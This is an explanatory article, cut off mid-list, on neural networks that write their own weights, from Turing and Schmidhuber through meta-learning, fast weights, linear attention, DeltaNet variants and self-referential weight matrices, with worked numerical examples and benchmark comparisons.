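# Neural networks that modify or generate their own weights

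## Weights, learning rules and what self-improvement would require

A neural network is a computer program that uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output. In most networks, people chose the procedure that sets the weights, and that procedure stays the same however much the network learns. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to make the procedure itself learnable by building networks that set the weights of other networks or their own, in the hope that a network could get better at learning.

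The hope is about forty years older than that work. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society, *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Alan Turing (1947) imagined a computer whose instruction tables (programs, in today's terms) could modify themselves "if good reason arose". After a while the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, and the machine might still be producing the results its makers wanted, only more efficiently. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more by his own work. Turing said that letting a machine alter its own instructions gives it a mechanism for learning from experience, but "this of course does not get us very far". *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), which reports a language model that edited its own weights, opens with Turing's remark but stops just before that caveat.

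Any program can overwrite its own numbers, but it is difficult to find a change that helps and then to find another.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers (a vector) and produces another list. The layer's weights form a table called the weight matrix, W. The number in row j and column k is the weight that unit j applies to the output of unit k in the layer before, according to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). To get its first output, the layer multiplies each input number by the matching entry in the first row and adds up the results. It does the same with each remaining row. For example, if the matrix has rows (2, 0, −1) and (1, 3, 0) and the input is (1, 2, 4), the first row gives 2 + 0 − 4 = −2 and the second gives 1 + 6 + 0 = 7. The layer then usually adds a constant to each result and applies a simple function, such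 as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the output is. This is the loss, a single number that shrinks as the network's outputs approach the desired ones. Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce it, and the smallest possible network is enough to show one step. Suppose a network has one weight, w = 2, and multiplies its input by it. The input is 3 and the right answer is 9. The network outputs 6, so the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w rises, here 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. It is negative, so raising w will lower the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight against the gradient by a small multiple of it, the step size α:

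W ← W − α ∇L(W)

With α = 0.01 the new weight is 2 + 0.18 = 2.18. The output rises to 6.54 and the loss falls to about 6.05. Training a large network updates all its weights at once in the same way, and repeats this over many examples.

People choose the weight-update formula, the step size and the loss. These are separate from the weights, and training doesn't change them. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), Jürgen Schmidhuber complained that every existing weight-change algorithm was "hard-wired" in this sense and had its own limitations. He wanted to know whether a network could, in principle, run and improve its own weight-change algorithm.

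A neural model's weights, too, are almost always fixed after training, according to *SoftModel* (2026), a paper on networks that grow during use. Slow weights are those that ordinary training sets and that stay constant while the network runs. When a chatbot picks up a user's name in conversation, it reads the name from the conversation's text, and its slow weights don't change. When the conversation ends, the name is lost unless another part of the system stored it.

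*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes models that write information into their parameters, or into another writable store, while in use. One of them, TTT-E2E, updates parts of a language model while the model processes a long text, by training it to predict each next word. The survey's key distinction is persistence, meaning that what a model encountered earlier has to influence what it does later.

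### The inner and the outer loop

Gradient descent from scratch is slow, and a big network can need millions of examples. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is an attempt to address both problems by training across many tasks. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop learns from the examples of one task, and the outer loop runs over a set of tasks and adjusts how the inner loop learns. Outer-loop training is called meta-training, and it produces a way of learning, whereas ordinary training produces a solution to one task.

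In a well-known example from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), each task was a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift. The network received ten points from a wave and had to predict the rest.

1. Start from weights θ, draw a wave, and compute the loss on ten of its points.
2. Take one gradient step with step size 0.01, which gives adapted weights θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ). This is the inner loop.
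3. Measure the loss of θ′ on fresh points from the same wave.
4. Do this for a batch of waves, then change θ in the direction that would have made the losses in step 3 smaller. This is the outer loop.
5. Discard every θ′, keep the new θ, and draw new waves.

The outer loop trains θ to be one step away from a good fit to whichever wave comes next, rather than to fit any particular wave. Doing this exactly means taking the gradient of a calculation that already contains a gradient. This takes a lot of computation, but the extra work turned out to matter little. On an image-recognition test with five classes and one example of each, Finn and colleagues got 48.7% accuracy with the full calculation and 48.1% with an approximation that needs less computation.

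After meta-training, the network could adapt to a new wave from only five points. When all the points lay in one half of the input range, it still inferred the shape of the other half, so it had learned something about sine waves in general. A network trained on the same waves in the ordinary way could not do this. Different waves have different outputs for the same input, and a network trained to fit all of them at once ends up with a poor starting point for any of them.

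So the learner did get better at learning, within a family of very similar tasks, but only its starting weights improved. The inner loop still used plain gradient descent, and the outer loop used Adam, a popular variant that people also designed by hand. Nothing in the experiment improved the outer loop. Adding a third loop to tune the second would leave the third with the same problem, because the top loop is always one that somebody wrote and that stays fixed.

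### Writing another network's weights, or one's own

Networks that write weights are an attempt to get around this, and they come in two forms.

One network can produce the weights, or the weight changes, of a second network. The second network's learning rule is then whatever the first network computes, so training can improve it, unlike a fixed formula. But the first network must itself be trained, usually by gradient descent. Schmidhuber declined to call such pairs self-referential because some of their weights change only through the conventional rule used to train the first network.

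His alternative was a single network that can read and change all of its own weights, including those that compute the changes. In principle, it could change how it changes itself, how it changes that process, and so on, without a separate loop for each level. He called the paper a thought experiment, and its claim is only that such a network is possible. A hand-designed gradient procedure still has to find the starting weights, which the network then changes as it runs.

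Generating another network's weights is a less obvious route to self-improvement than self-modification. The case for it goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea concerns a feedback process in technological development and does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. A network that could write the weights of a better weight-writing network would be an example of such a process.

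A generator can keep producing good networks without ever producing a better generator, in which case its output does not feed back into self-improvement. A self-modifying network has that feedback built in, but a bad update can damage the weights it would need to repair the mistake.

### What would count as open-ended

Open-ended self-improvement is a much stronger condition than improvement alone, because each round of change must make the next more effective, indefinitely and without new design from outside.

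The first requirement for self-improvement is that the system gets better at improving itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this point to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s distinguished gains in a system's capacity to improve from gains in its task performance. Meta-training makes the sine-wave network learn waves faster, but it doesn't make the network better at designing meta-training.

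Gains can also shrink even when each improvement helps produce the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of AI research as a whole, compares two quantities. Recursive gain is how much present capability speeds up further research, and frontier hardness is how much harder further improvement gets as capability advances. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 units on a scale with no upper limit, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total rises every round but never passes 20. If each round added at least as much as the last, the total would grow without limit. A few rounds of rising scores are therefore weak evidence of open-ended improvement, and checking whether the gains are shrinking is more informative.

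In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all studied what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external standard. They reserve "open-ended" for systems that also modify the standard or the mechanism of improvement, with no fixed external anchor. This distinction differs somewhat from the one drawn above. A learner could, in principle, keep improving its learning rule in pursuit of one unchanging goal, and it seems odd for a definition not to count this as open-ended. But their survey does show how rarely anyone has attempted open-ended self-improvement.

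### Four questions to put to a method

The word "self-improving" covers most methods that write weights, though they work in very different ways. Four questions help tell them apart.

1. What writes the change? In ordinary training it is a formula. It can also be a network, or a language model reasoning in words about which numbers to alter. If the writer is a fixed formula, it will write the thousandth change exactly as it wrote the first. Only a writer that can itself change has any chance of getting better at writing.

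2. Which weights can it reach, and do these include the ones that do the writing? Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, call this mutable scope, and in their account it runs from a system's outputs, through its parameters, to the procedures that evaluate and update it. Wide reach alone is not enough. The outer loop of the sine-wave experiment could change every weight in the network, but the thing doing the writing was not made of weights.

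3. What decides that the change stays? This is the acceptance test, and it corresponds to Turing's "good reason". Chen and colleagues note that "better" always means better according to some evaluator, so a method can be no more trustworthy than its test. Gong and colleagues treat proposing a change, selecting it and committing it as separate steps. Gradient descent runs them together: the loss supplies the direction, and the step goes in without a further check. Other methods propose first and judge afterwards, by a score on practice problems or, in the case of the Gödel machine, by a mathematical proof that the change is worth making. A score is cheap and can mislead, while a proof is reliable and may be impossible to find.

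4. Do the changes persist, and do they build on each other? A change that disappears at the end of a task cannot help with the next one. Persistence is still not accumulation, because ten edits that all start from the same original weights amount to ten first rounds. Building on earlier changes also carries a risk of its own. When the results of one learning loop feed into another, van Duijn and colleagues warn, each is chasing a target that the other keeps moving, and training can become unstable. A common remedy is to slow one of the loops down. In the sine-wave experiment the adapted weights vanished after every task, and only the starting weights carried over. Those did improve step upon step, until meta-training ended and it was up to people to decide what to train next.

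## Fast weights: networks that write temporary weights as they run

A fast-weight network changes its own weights as it runs. One part of the network computes changes to the weights of another part at every step of the input, which in a language model means at every token (a word or a piece of one). Finn and colleagues' sine-wave network, by contrast, adapted to a new task only when a separate program computed a gradient and changed its weights. Some of the largest open language models now use fast weights in most of their layers, mainly because processing long texts this way takes fewer computing resources.

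### From changeable connections to a learned programmer

In 1981 the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg proposed giving each connection in a network two weights, a slow one and a fast one that depends on the current context, and multiplying them to get the connection's strength. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut added the two weights instead, and trained both sets by gradient descent with different step sizes. As Irie and Gershman (2025) point out in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, neither proposal had a way to learn how the fast weights should change from moment to moment.

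In 1991 and 1992, Schmidhuber described a design in which a slow network receives the input and outputs changes to the weights of a fast network, which produces the answer. Gradient descent trains the slow network to make useful changes. He meant this as an alternative to recurrent networks, which carry information forward in a vector of unit outputs. A recurrent network with 100 such units needs 10,000 trained weights to connect them, but its memory is only 100 numbers. In a fast-weight network, the 10,000 weights can be the memory.

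A network with a separate output for each of those 10,000 weights would be very large. In Schmidhuber's most influential solution, the slow network outputs two vectors of 100 numbers, and their outer product fills the whole matrix.

In 2016 Jimmy Ba, Hinton and colleagues returned to fast weights and showed that one recurrent version is equivalent to a form of attention, the mechanism that soon became central to language models.

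### Writing and reading with outer products

At each step the slow weights turn the current input x into three vectors: a key k, a value v and a query q. The key works like an address, the value is what the network stores there, and the query is the address it reads from. The fast weight matrix W starts at zero. Each step then has a write and a read:

W ← W + v kᵀ

y = W q

The entry of v kᵀ in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. Associative memories from the 1960s and 1970s used the same product, but their designers chose the patterns to store. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) stress in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that the networks of the early 1990s learned to generate their own keys and values.

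Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one, so W is a single row. The first key is k₁ = (1, 0), with value 1. The second is k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with value 2.

1. The first write gives W = (1, 0).
2. The second write adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), so W = (2.2, 1.6).
3. Reading with k₁ gives 2.2 instead of 1.
4. Reading with k₂ gives 2.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.6 instead of 2.

Both readings are wrong because the keys overlap. Their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, is 0.6, so each reading also includes 0.6 times the other value, giving 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2 and 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. If the keys were at right angles, their dot product would be zero and both readings would be exact.

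### Linear attention is the same computation

The attention layers of the Transformer, the design behind most language models, also compute a key, a value and a query for each token, but they keep every key and value in a growing list. To read from this list, a layer takes the dot product of the query with every stored key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the layer outputs the average of the values, weighted by those shares. The computation needed for each new token therefore grows with the length of the text.

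Schlag and colleagues showed what happens without the softmax. If K and V are the matrices whose columns are the stored keys and values, the output becomes

V(Kᵀq) = (V Kᵀ)q = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ)q = W q

The two sides differ only in the order of multiplication. On the left, the layer compares the query with every key and then combines the values. On the right, it has already added up the outer products, and their sum is exactly Schmidhuber's fast weight matrix. In the example, the query (1, 0) scores 1 and 0.6 against the two keys, so attention without softmax outputs 1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2, the same wrong answer as before.

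This is called linear attention because the total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2020 with a step that rescales the output. Later models mostly left out the rescaling, and without it linear attention and the outer-product network perform the same computation.

Softmax lets a Transformer pick out one memory among many, and dropping it weakens that ability. If the scores in the example were ten times larger, 10 and 6, softmax would put 98% of the weight on the first value and output 1.02. Irie and Gershman conclude from the equivalence that, without softmax, even an endlessly growing list of keys and values is no more powerful than one matrix of fixed size.

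### Interference and the delta rule

If each key has d numbers, at most d keys can be at right angles to one another, so a matrix that takes these keys as input can hold only d values without interference. Schlag and colleagues tested this limit by training small models to store random key-value pairs and then retrieve one of them. With keys of 64 numbers, linear attention started to make errors at about 60 pairs. Expanding the keys to 128, 256 or 384 numbers raised the limit accordingly. Softmax attention did better than all of these, although it also had trouble with more than 500 pairs.

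Plain writes have another weakness, which is that they can't replace anything. If a text first gives a meeting time as three o'clock and then as four, the matrix ends up holding the sum of both. Schlag and colleagues' remedy was the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had published in 1960 as a way to train simple networks:

W ← W + β(v − W k)kᵀ

Here W k is the value the matrix currently returns for the key. The write adds only the difference between the desired value and W k, multiplied by a write strength β that the slow weights also compute. With β = 1, the example goes as follows.

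1. The matrix is empty, so the first write is the same as before and gives W = (1, 0).
2. Reading with k₂ returns 0.6. The desired value is 2, so the correction is 1.4.
3. The second write adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12), so W = (1.84, 1.12).
4. Reading with k₂ now gives 1.84 × 0.6 + 1.12 × 0.8 = 2, which is exactly right. Reading with k₁ gives 1.84.

When β = 1 and the key has length one, the newest value is always exact. Older values can still be wrong, although here the error on the first falls from 1.2 to 0.84. The matrix W = (1, 1.75) would return both values, 1 and 2, exactly. The delta rule doesn't find this solution because each write corrects the output for one key without accounting for the others, and the network sees each pair only once.

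The delta rule is also gradient descent. The squared-error loss ½‖W k − v‖² has gradient (W k − v)kᵀ with respect to W, and one gradient descent step of size β gives the formula above. So the network trains its fast weights as it reads, taking one gradient step per token on targets computed by its slow weights. In meta-learning terms, these updates are the inner loop, and the ordinary training of the slow weights is the outer loop.

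Schlag and colleagues then trained language models on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. At about 90 million weights, a Transformer scored 29.6, while linear attention scored 33.0 with plain writes and 31.5 with the delta rule. The gap between the two write rules was much larger when the fast weights carried over from one stretch of text to the next. The delta rule improved to 29.4, while plain writes failed, with a perplexity above 260. A Transformer-XL, a version of the Transformer built for long texts, reached 25.5 but used almost 50 times as much memory as the delta rule. With the same amount of memory, it scored 65.5.

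### In-context learning as a change of weights

Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input, without further training. Fast weights offer a way to understand this ability, which is called in-context learning. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how to set the slow weights of a plain outer-product network so that running it is the same as doing gradient descent on the examples.

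A simple case is the task of doubling a number, with the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. The slow weights use each input as the key and its answer, scaled by a step size of 0.2, as the value. The writes add 0.4 × 1 and 0.8 × 2, so the fast weight becomes 2. A query of 3 then returns 6. One step of gradient descent from a weight of zero, on the same two examples and with the same step size, also gives 2. (The perfect fit depends on the step size. With 0.1 the weight would be 1, and the answer 3.)

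This construction was made by hand, so it proves that such a network can learn by gradient descent but not that trained language models do. Linear attention literally changes a weight matrix, but for softmax attention the weight change is at most an analogy, since no fixed-size matrix holds the result. Irie and Gershman also note that in 2001 researchers trained ordinary recurrent networks, without fast weights, to learn from examples. They attribute in-context learning to the training, because predicting the next token and then seeing the right answer, over a vast range of texts, has the form of meta-training.

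### From DeltaNet to the largest open models

For three years the delta rule remained a small-scale method, because each write depends on the result of the previous one and graphics chips are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a way to do much of this work in parallel in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*. A delta-rule write is equivalent to a plain write with a corrected value, and their algorithm computes the corrected values for a whole chunk of text, usually 64 or 128 tokens, at once. Only the matrix passes from one chunk to the next. They trained a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, and it beat Mamba and GLA, two other designs with fixed-size memories.

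DeltaNet still had no quick way to forget. It replaces one association at a time, so when a text changes subject, everything about the old subject stays in the matrix. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a factor α between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole matrix before each write:

W ← αW + β(v − αW k)kᵀ

Gated DeltaNet adds a forgetting factor, α, to the delta rule. The slow weights compute α from the input. A value near 0 wipes the memory, and a value of 1 gives the plain delta rule. In one test, Gated DeltaNet retrieved a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens of ordinary text 92.2% of the time, against 18.6% for DeltaNet and 56.2% for Mamba2, which fades old memories but adds new ones without the delta rule. With 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, DeltaNet did better than Gated DeltaNet, 98.8% to 91.8%. This makes sense if forgetting helps mainly when the memory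 fills with varied information, since repetitive filler adds little.

But these percentages vary a lot between training runs. When Oh, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size for *Integral DeltaNet*, DeltaNet scored 80.6% and Gated DeltaNet scored 89.8% on the same kind of test in ordinary text, so forgetting still helped, but by much less.

Researchers have since varied the write rule in many ways. One change lets β go up to 2. A write with β = 2 and a value of zero flips the sign of whatever the matrix holds under that key, so a layer can track whether it has seen an odd or even number of something. DeltaProduct makes several writes per token, which also helps with this kind of tracking, according to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026). Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single factor α with a separate one for each entry of the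 key, so a layer can forget some things quickly and keep others. If all these factors are equal, it reduces to Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows.

Both designs are now in large models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers, and Qwen's model card lists 48 of them as Gated DeltaNet and 16 as full attention. Each Gated DeltaNet layer keeps 48 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers, so the model has about 38 million fast weights, or one for every 700 slow ones. Qwen uses the same three-to-one ratio of layers in the 397-billion-weight version. A language model has also edited weights in these linear-attention layers directly. In July 2026, Moonshot's AI brand, Kimi (2026), announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights that can read a million tokens at once. According to SGLang, a project that makes software for running language models, Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta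 Attention, also with three fast-weight layers for every full-attention layer.

### Fast weights that form a deeper network

The delta rule trains a matrix by gradient descent, and the same approach can train a larger model. In the test-time-training (TTT) layers of Yu Sun and colleagues, the fast weights make up a small network, which may have several layers. Each write is a gradient step on those weights. Titans, by Ali Behrouz and colleagues, adds momentum, so each step also includes a fraction of the previous ones and a surprising passage continues to influence later writes. Titans also combines this memory with ordinary attention to nearby text.

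A deeper fast network can store more complicated relations between keys and values than a matrix can. But the shortcut that made DeltaNet fast relies on linear writes, and Oh and colleagues note that nonlinear ones can take more computation and are harder to run in parallel. One remedy is to update once per large chunk of text rather than at every token. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes In-Place TTT, which does this with the model's existing weights instead of adding a new memory. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), all layers read and write one shared set of fast weights, so the updates for each chunk merge into a single operation.

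More powerful writes help little if the slow weights select the wrong information to store. Training usually rewards a model for predicting the next token, and most next tokens don't depend on anything thousands of tokens back. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) therefore used reinforcement learning to reward predictions of longer stretches of text. Average scores on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, were 25% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in one comparison and 8% higher in another.

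### How much fast weights recall

Oh and colleagues made the most informative comparison from 2026, because they trained every design from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens. All the models below have 1.3 billion weights. The memory column shows memory use for eight texts at once.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | Average accuracy on six retrieval tasks | Finding a long identifier in 4,000 tokens | Memory at 64,000 tokens |
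|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 15.90 | 45.6% | 69.8% | 83.7 GiB |
| DeltaNet | 15.73 | 32.8% | 21.0% | 2.9 GiB |
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.08 | 34.7% | 20.0% | 2.9 GiB |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 15.33 | 35.4% | 24.8% | 2.9 GiB |
| Integral DeltaNet (Kimi version) | 15.00 | 37.3% | 41.6% | 3.0 GiB |

Networks with fast weights now predict text as well as Transformers do, using a small fraction of the memory. They are still clearly worse at finding a specific detail in the text. Better write rules have narrowed this gap over five years but have not closed it.

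Oh and colleagues explain why no write rule could close the gap completely. If one key is the sum of two others, k₁ = k₂ + k₃, then W k₁ = W k₂ + W k₃ for any matrix W. If the right answer is "yes" for k₂ and k₃ but "no" for k₁, the matrix must get at least one of them wrong, whatever the network writes to it. Their model gets around this by keeping a second matrix, a running average of the first one's past states. The slow weights set how much to read from each matrix for each query, so the model can recover an old value that later writes have damaged.

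Large models deal with the problem more directly by keeping some full-attention layers. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a 48-billion-weight hybrid with a full-attention model trained the same way. The hybrid did better on every task tested, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. The models in the table have no full-attention layers, which is why their results seem to conflict with this one. The success of Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 is therefore evidence that fast weights can supplement attention with little computation, but much weaker evidence that they could replace it.

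### Why wide use did not bring self-improvement

Millions of people now use networks that rewrite some of their own weights at every token, but these networks don't get better at learning as they run. This is mainly because they change only their fast weights. The slow weights, which compute the keys, values and write strengths, stay fixed during use, as *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) explains. The update formula is also fixed, and the fast-weight matrix may recall facts less accurately as it fills up.

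In a network with many layers, what one layer reads from its fast weights becomes part of the next layer's input, and so affects the keys and values that the next layer computes. Earlier writes can therefore change later ones, and a model might in principle improve how it learns as it reads a text. But the slow weights still determine how stored content affects the next write, so training has already set the range of learning methods available to the model.

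The fast weights are also temporary. They start again from zero for each new text, as in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026), and systems normally discard them when the conversation ends. This is more a choice than a technical limit. Schlag and colleagues carried them over between stretches of text, and Kimi has written software that saves the state a model reaches after a shared opening text, so the model doesn't have to process that text again. Saving the matrix for years would give the model a longer memory, but it wouldn't increase the matrix's fixed capacity or change how the model writes to it.

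Fast-weight networks have improved a great deal since 2021 through changes made from outside the networks. People devised successors to the delta rule and changed the training so that the slow weights would write more useful information into the fast weights. Models have begun to help with this work. Kimi reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's optimisation of low-level chip code late in K3's development. That early version contributed to its successor by writing code, and its fast weights played the same part in this as in any other task.

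Irie and Gershman compare training slow weights to evolution, and writing fast weights to an animal's learning during its lifetime. Today's models constantly update their fast weights as they run, but don't carry what they learn over into their slow weights. One way to change this is to let a network also rewrite the weights that determine these updates, as *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022) does with the same delta rule.

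## Weight matrices that modify themselves

In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber proposed a network with a self-referential weight matrix (SRWM), which can rewrite all of its own entries, so the network has no fixed slow weights. Researchers first trained an SRWM on standard tests nearly thirty years later.

### The introspective network

The design starts from an ordinary recurrent network. Schmidhuber (1993), in *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm*, gave every connection a binary address and added special units through which the network can inspect and change its own weights:

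- Evaluation inputs show the network its latest errors.
- Analysing outputs give the address of a weight to read, and a value input then receives that weight's current value.
- Modifying outputs give the address of a weight to change, and one more output, Δ, sets the size of the change.

A network with 10,000 connections needs 14 analysing units and 14 modifying units, because 14 binary digits are enough to number them all. At every step, each weight w changes as follows:

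w ← w + Δ · g(‖address of w − modifying outputs‖²)

The function g is close to 1 when the distance is zero and falls quickly towards 0. Suppose there are only eight connections, with three-digit addresses, and the modifying units output (0.9, 0.1, 1). The squared distance to address 101 is 0.02, so that weight receives nearly all of Δ. The squared distance to every other address is at least 0.8, so the other weights hardly move. Because g is smooth, whereas an exact lookup would jump from one address to the next, training by gradient descent can use the effect that a slightly different output would have had on the final error.

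The connections that feed the modifying units also have addresses, so the network can change what it will write next. Schmidhuber argued that, given enough time and storage, such a network could run any weight-change algorithm that a computer can run.

Gradient descent adjusts only the weights that the network starts each sequence with. The network changes its own weights as it processes the sequence. The training procedure then adds up the errors, backpropagates them through all those changes, and adjusts the starting weights before the next sequence.

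The procedure takes a great deal of computation because it has to track how each current weight depends on each starting weight. With 10,000 connections, that means updating 100 million numbers at every step. Schmidhuber also expected training to get stuck often, at starting weights that no small change would improve even though much better ones exist. He derived the equations and the gradients but left experiments for future work.

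cybertronai's *self-referential-weight-matrix*, a recent reconstruction in code, credits the original work with a toy experiment, but neither of the 1993 papers reports one. The reconstruction itself learned to recognise four logical functions, such as AND and OR, from four examples each, with over 99% accuracy in seven of eight training runs. But its programmers expected a single self-changing matrix to be much harder to train, so they used separate slow and fast weights, which makes this a test of fast weights more than of self-reference.

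### One matrix that trains itself

In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, Kazuki Irie, Schmidhuber and two colleagues replaced the addresses with keys and queries. The 1993 network changed about one weight at a time, whereas this one can change its whole matrix in a single write. Each step has four lines:

y, k, q, β = W φ(x)

v̄ = W φ(k)

v = W φ(q)

W ← W + σ(β)(v − v̄) φ(k)ᵀ

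1. The matrix multiplies the input x, and the result splits into four parts: the output y, a key k, a query q and a rate β. The function φ is usually softmax.
2. The matrix reads what it currently returns for the key.
3. It also reads what it returns for the query.
4. A delta-rule write moves the first reading towards the second. The function σ squeezes the rate to between 0 and 1.

In DeltaNet, the slow weights supply the value to store. Here the value comes from the same matrix that the write will change.

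A matrix with two columns shows the effect. Suppose φ(x) and φ(k) are both (1, 0) and φ(q) is (0, 1), so the key selects the first column and the query selects the second. The entries that produce y are 1 in the first column and 3 in the second, those that produce β are 0 and 2, and the columns are otherwise the same. The network outputs 1, with a learning rate of σ(0) = 0.5. The write therefore moves the first column halfway to the second, changing its entries for y and β to 2 and 1. When the same input arrives again, the output is 2 and the learning rate is σ(1) = 0.73, so the next write will cover 73% of the remaining distance instead of half.

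The last line of the algorithm is equivalent to

W ← W [I + σ(β)(φ(q) − φ(k)) φ(k)ᵀ]

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Each new column is therefore a combination of old columns. The input influences which columns the network combines and in what proportions, but all the material comes from the starting matrix, and gradient descent finds that matrix. (In practice the network computes four rates, one for each part of W, and the same holds within each part.)

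Irie and colleagues had earlier added another level, using one fast-weight network to program the slow weights of another, but the weights at the top level stayed fixed. Using a single matrix that modifies itself avoids the need for a fixed top level.

### What the modern version could do

DeltaNet is the most useful comparison, because its slow weights stay fixed. The table shows results from three kinds of test. In the first, a network receives labelled images from five classes and then classifies a new image. In the second, it classifies a stream of images and receives each correct label one step late. The stream switches without warning between handwritten characters and photographs. The third uses ProcGen, a set of video games that generate new levels, and the scores are for levels not used in training.

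| Test | DeltaNet | SRWM |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, one example per class | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Photographs, five examples per class | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Photographs, after characters in the same stream | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Characters, after photographs in the same stream | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| Six games (normalised score) | 18.6 | 20.0 |

On the single-task image tests, self-modification made little difference to accuracy, although the SRWM had fewer trained weights (3.6 million against 5.5 million on photographs). Finn and colleagues' method did slightly better than both, at 48.7% and 63.1%. Training was also unreliable, and with many settings some runs never did better than guessing (20%).

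The games show more clearly that changing weights during play helps. Without the self-modification mechanism, the same network scored 15.3. Irie and colleagues were unsure whether the weights would stay stable if changes accumulated over a whole game, so they also tried resetting them every 50 steps. That version scored only 16.1, so the accumulated changes matter. But DeltaNet got most of this benefit without rewriting its own learning rule, and the SRWM's 1.4-point lead is smaller than the typical spread between results, about 1.8. In four games where the player sees only part of the world, making DeltaNet's slow weights self-modifying raised its score on the training levels from 51.8 to 59.0, but on new levels only from 38.0 to 38.5.

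*Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions* (2023) found that self-reference has a clearer advantage on exact logical tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) reports that an SRWM was always right on both of its test sets, whereas DeltaNet scored 98.2% on one and 10.1% on the other. An LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997 with fixed weights, was also always right, and DeltaNet can track whether a count is odd or even if its write strength can go up to 2. So self-reference is one of several ways to get this ability.

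### Selection instead of gradient descent

Gradient descent found the starting weights in all these experiments. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, proved that in that case self-modification gives a network no fundamentally new abilities, because a large enough recurrent network with fixed weights can store a copy of the self-modifying network's weights in its unit outputs and make the same changes there. Self-modification becomes essential only when nothing outside the network adjusts the weights, because any weight the network couldn't change would keep its random starting value.

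They therefore removed the gradient-based outer loop. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, works as follows:

1. Put one network with random weights into a pool.
2. Pick a network from the pool, strongly favouring those with higher average reward.
3. Run it for 1,000 steps, during which it changes its own weights using a version of the SRWM rule.
4. Add the changed network to the pool and go back to step 2.

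Chance events in the task make copies of the same network develop differently, and selection acts on these differences. The success-story algorithm, from 1997, also had no gradient-based outer loop. It undid self-modifications when average reward fell, but followed only one lineage.

In the simplest test, the network chose between an option that always gave a reward and one that never did. It learned to pick the rewarding option after about 40 rounds, no faster than hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result. When the two options swapped roles at random times, the evolved networks adapted, provided they received the reward as an input.

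On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, self-modification improved the score faster than hill climbing and reached about 100 steps of balancing. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that selection had favoured networks that were good at changing themselves, as well as those good at balancing. If so, improvement was helping further improvement, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The networks' own changes may have been better than random noise from the beginning. Freezing the weights that compute the changes would have separated the two explanations.

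People still supplied the score, the selection rule and the form of the weight update. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their method is a very simple outer loop.

### HOPE

Behrouz and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, took self-modification to much larger models. The self-modifying part of their language model, HOPE, divides the work of an SRWM among five memories, each a small two-layer network. One stores content. The others produce the key, the value, the learning rate η and a retention factor α, which determines how much of the old memory survives each write. For every token:

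1. The memories compute k, v, η and α from the input.
2. Each memory M processes v to produce a target of its own, M(v).
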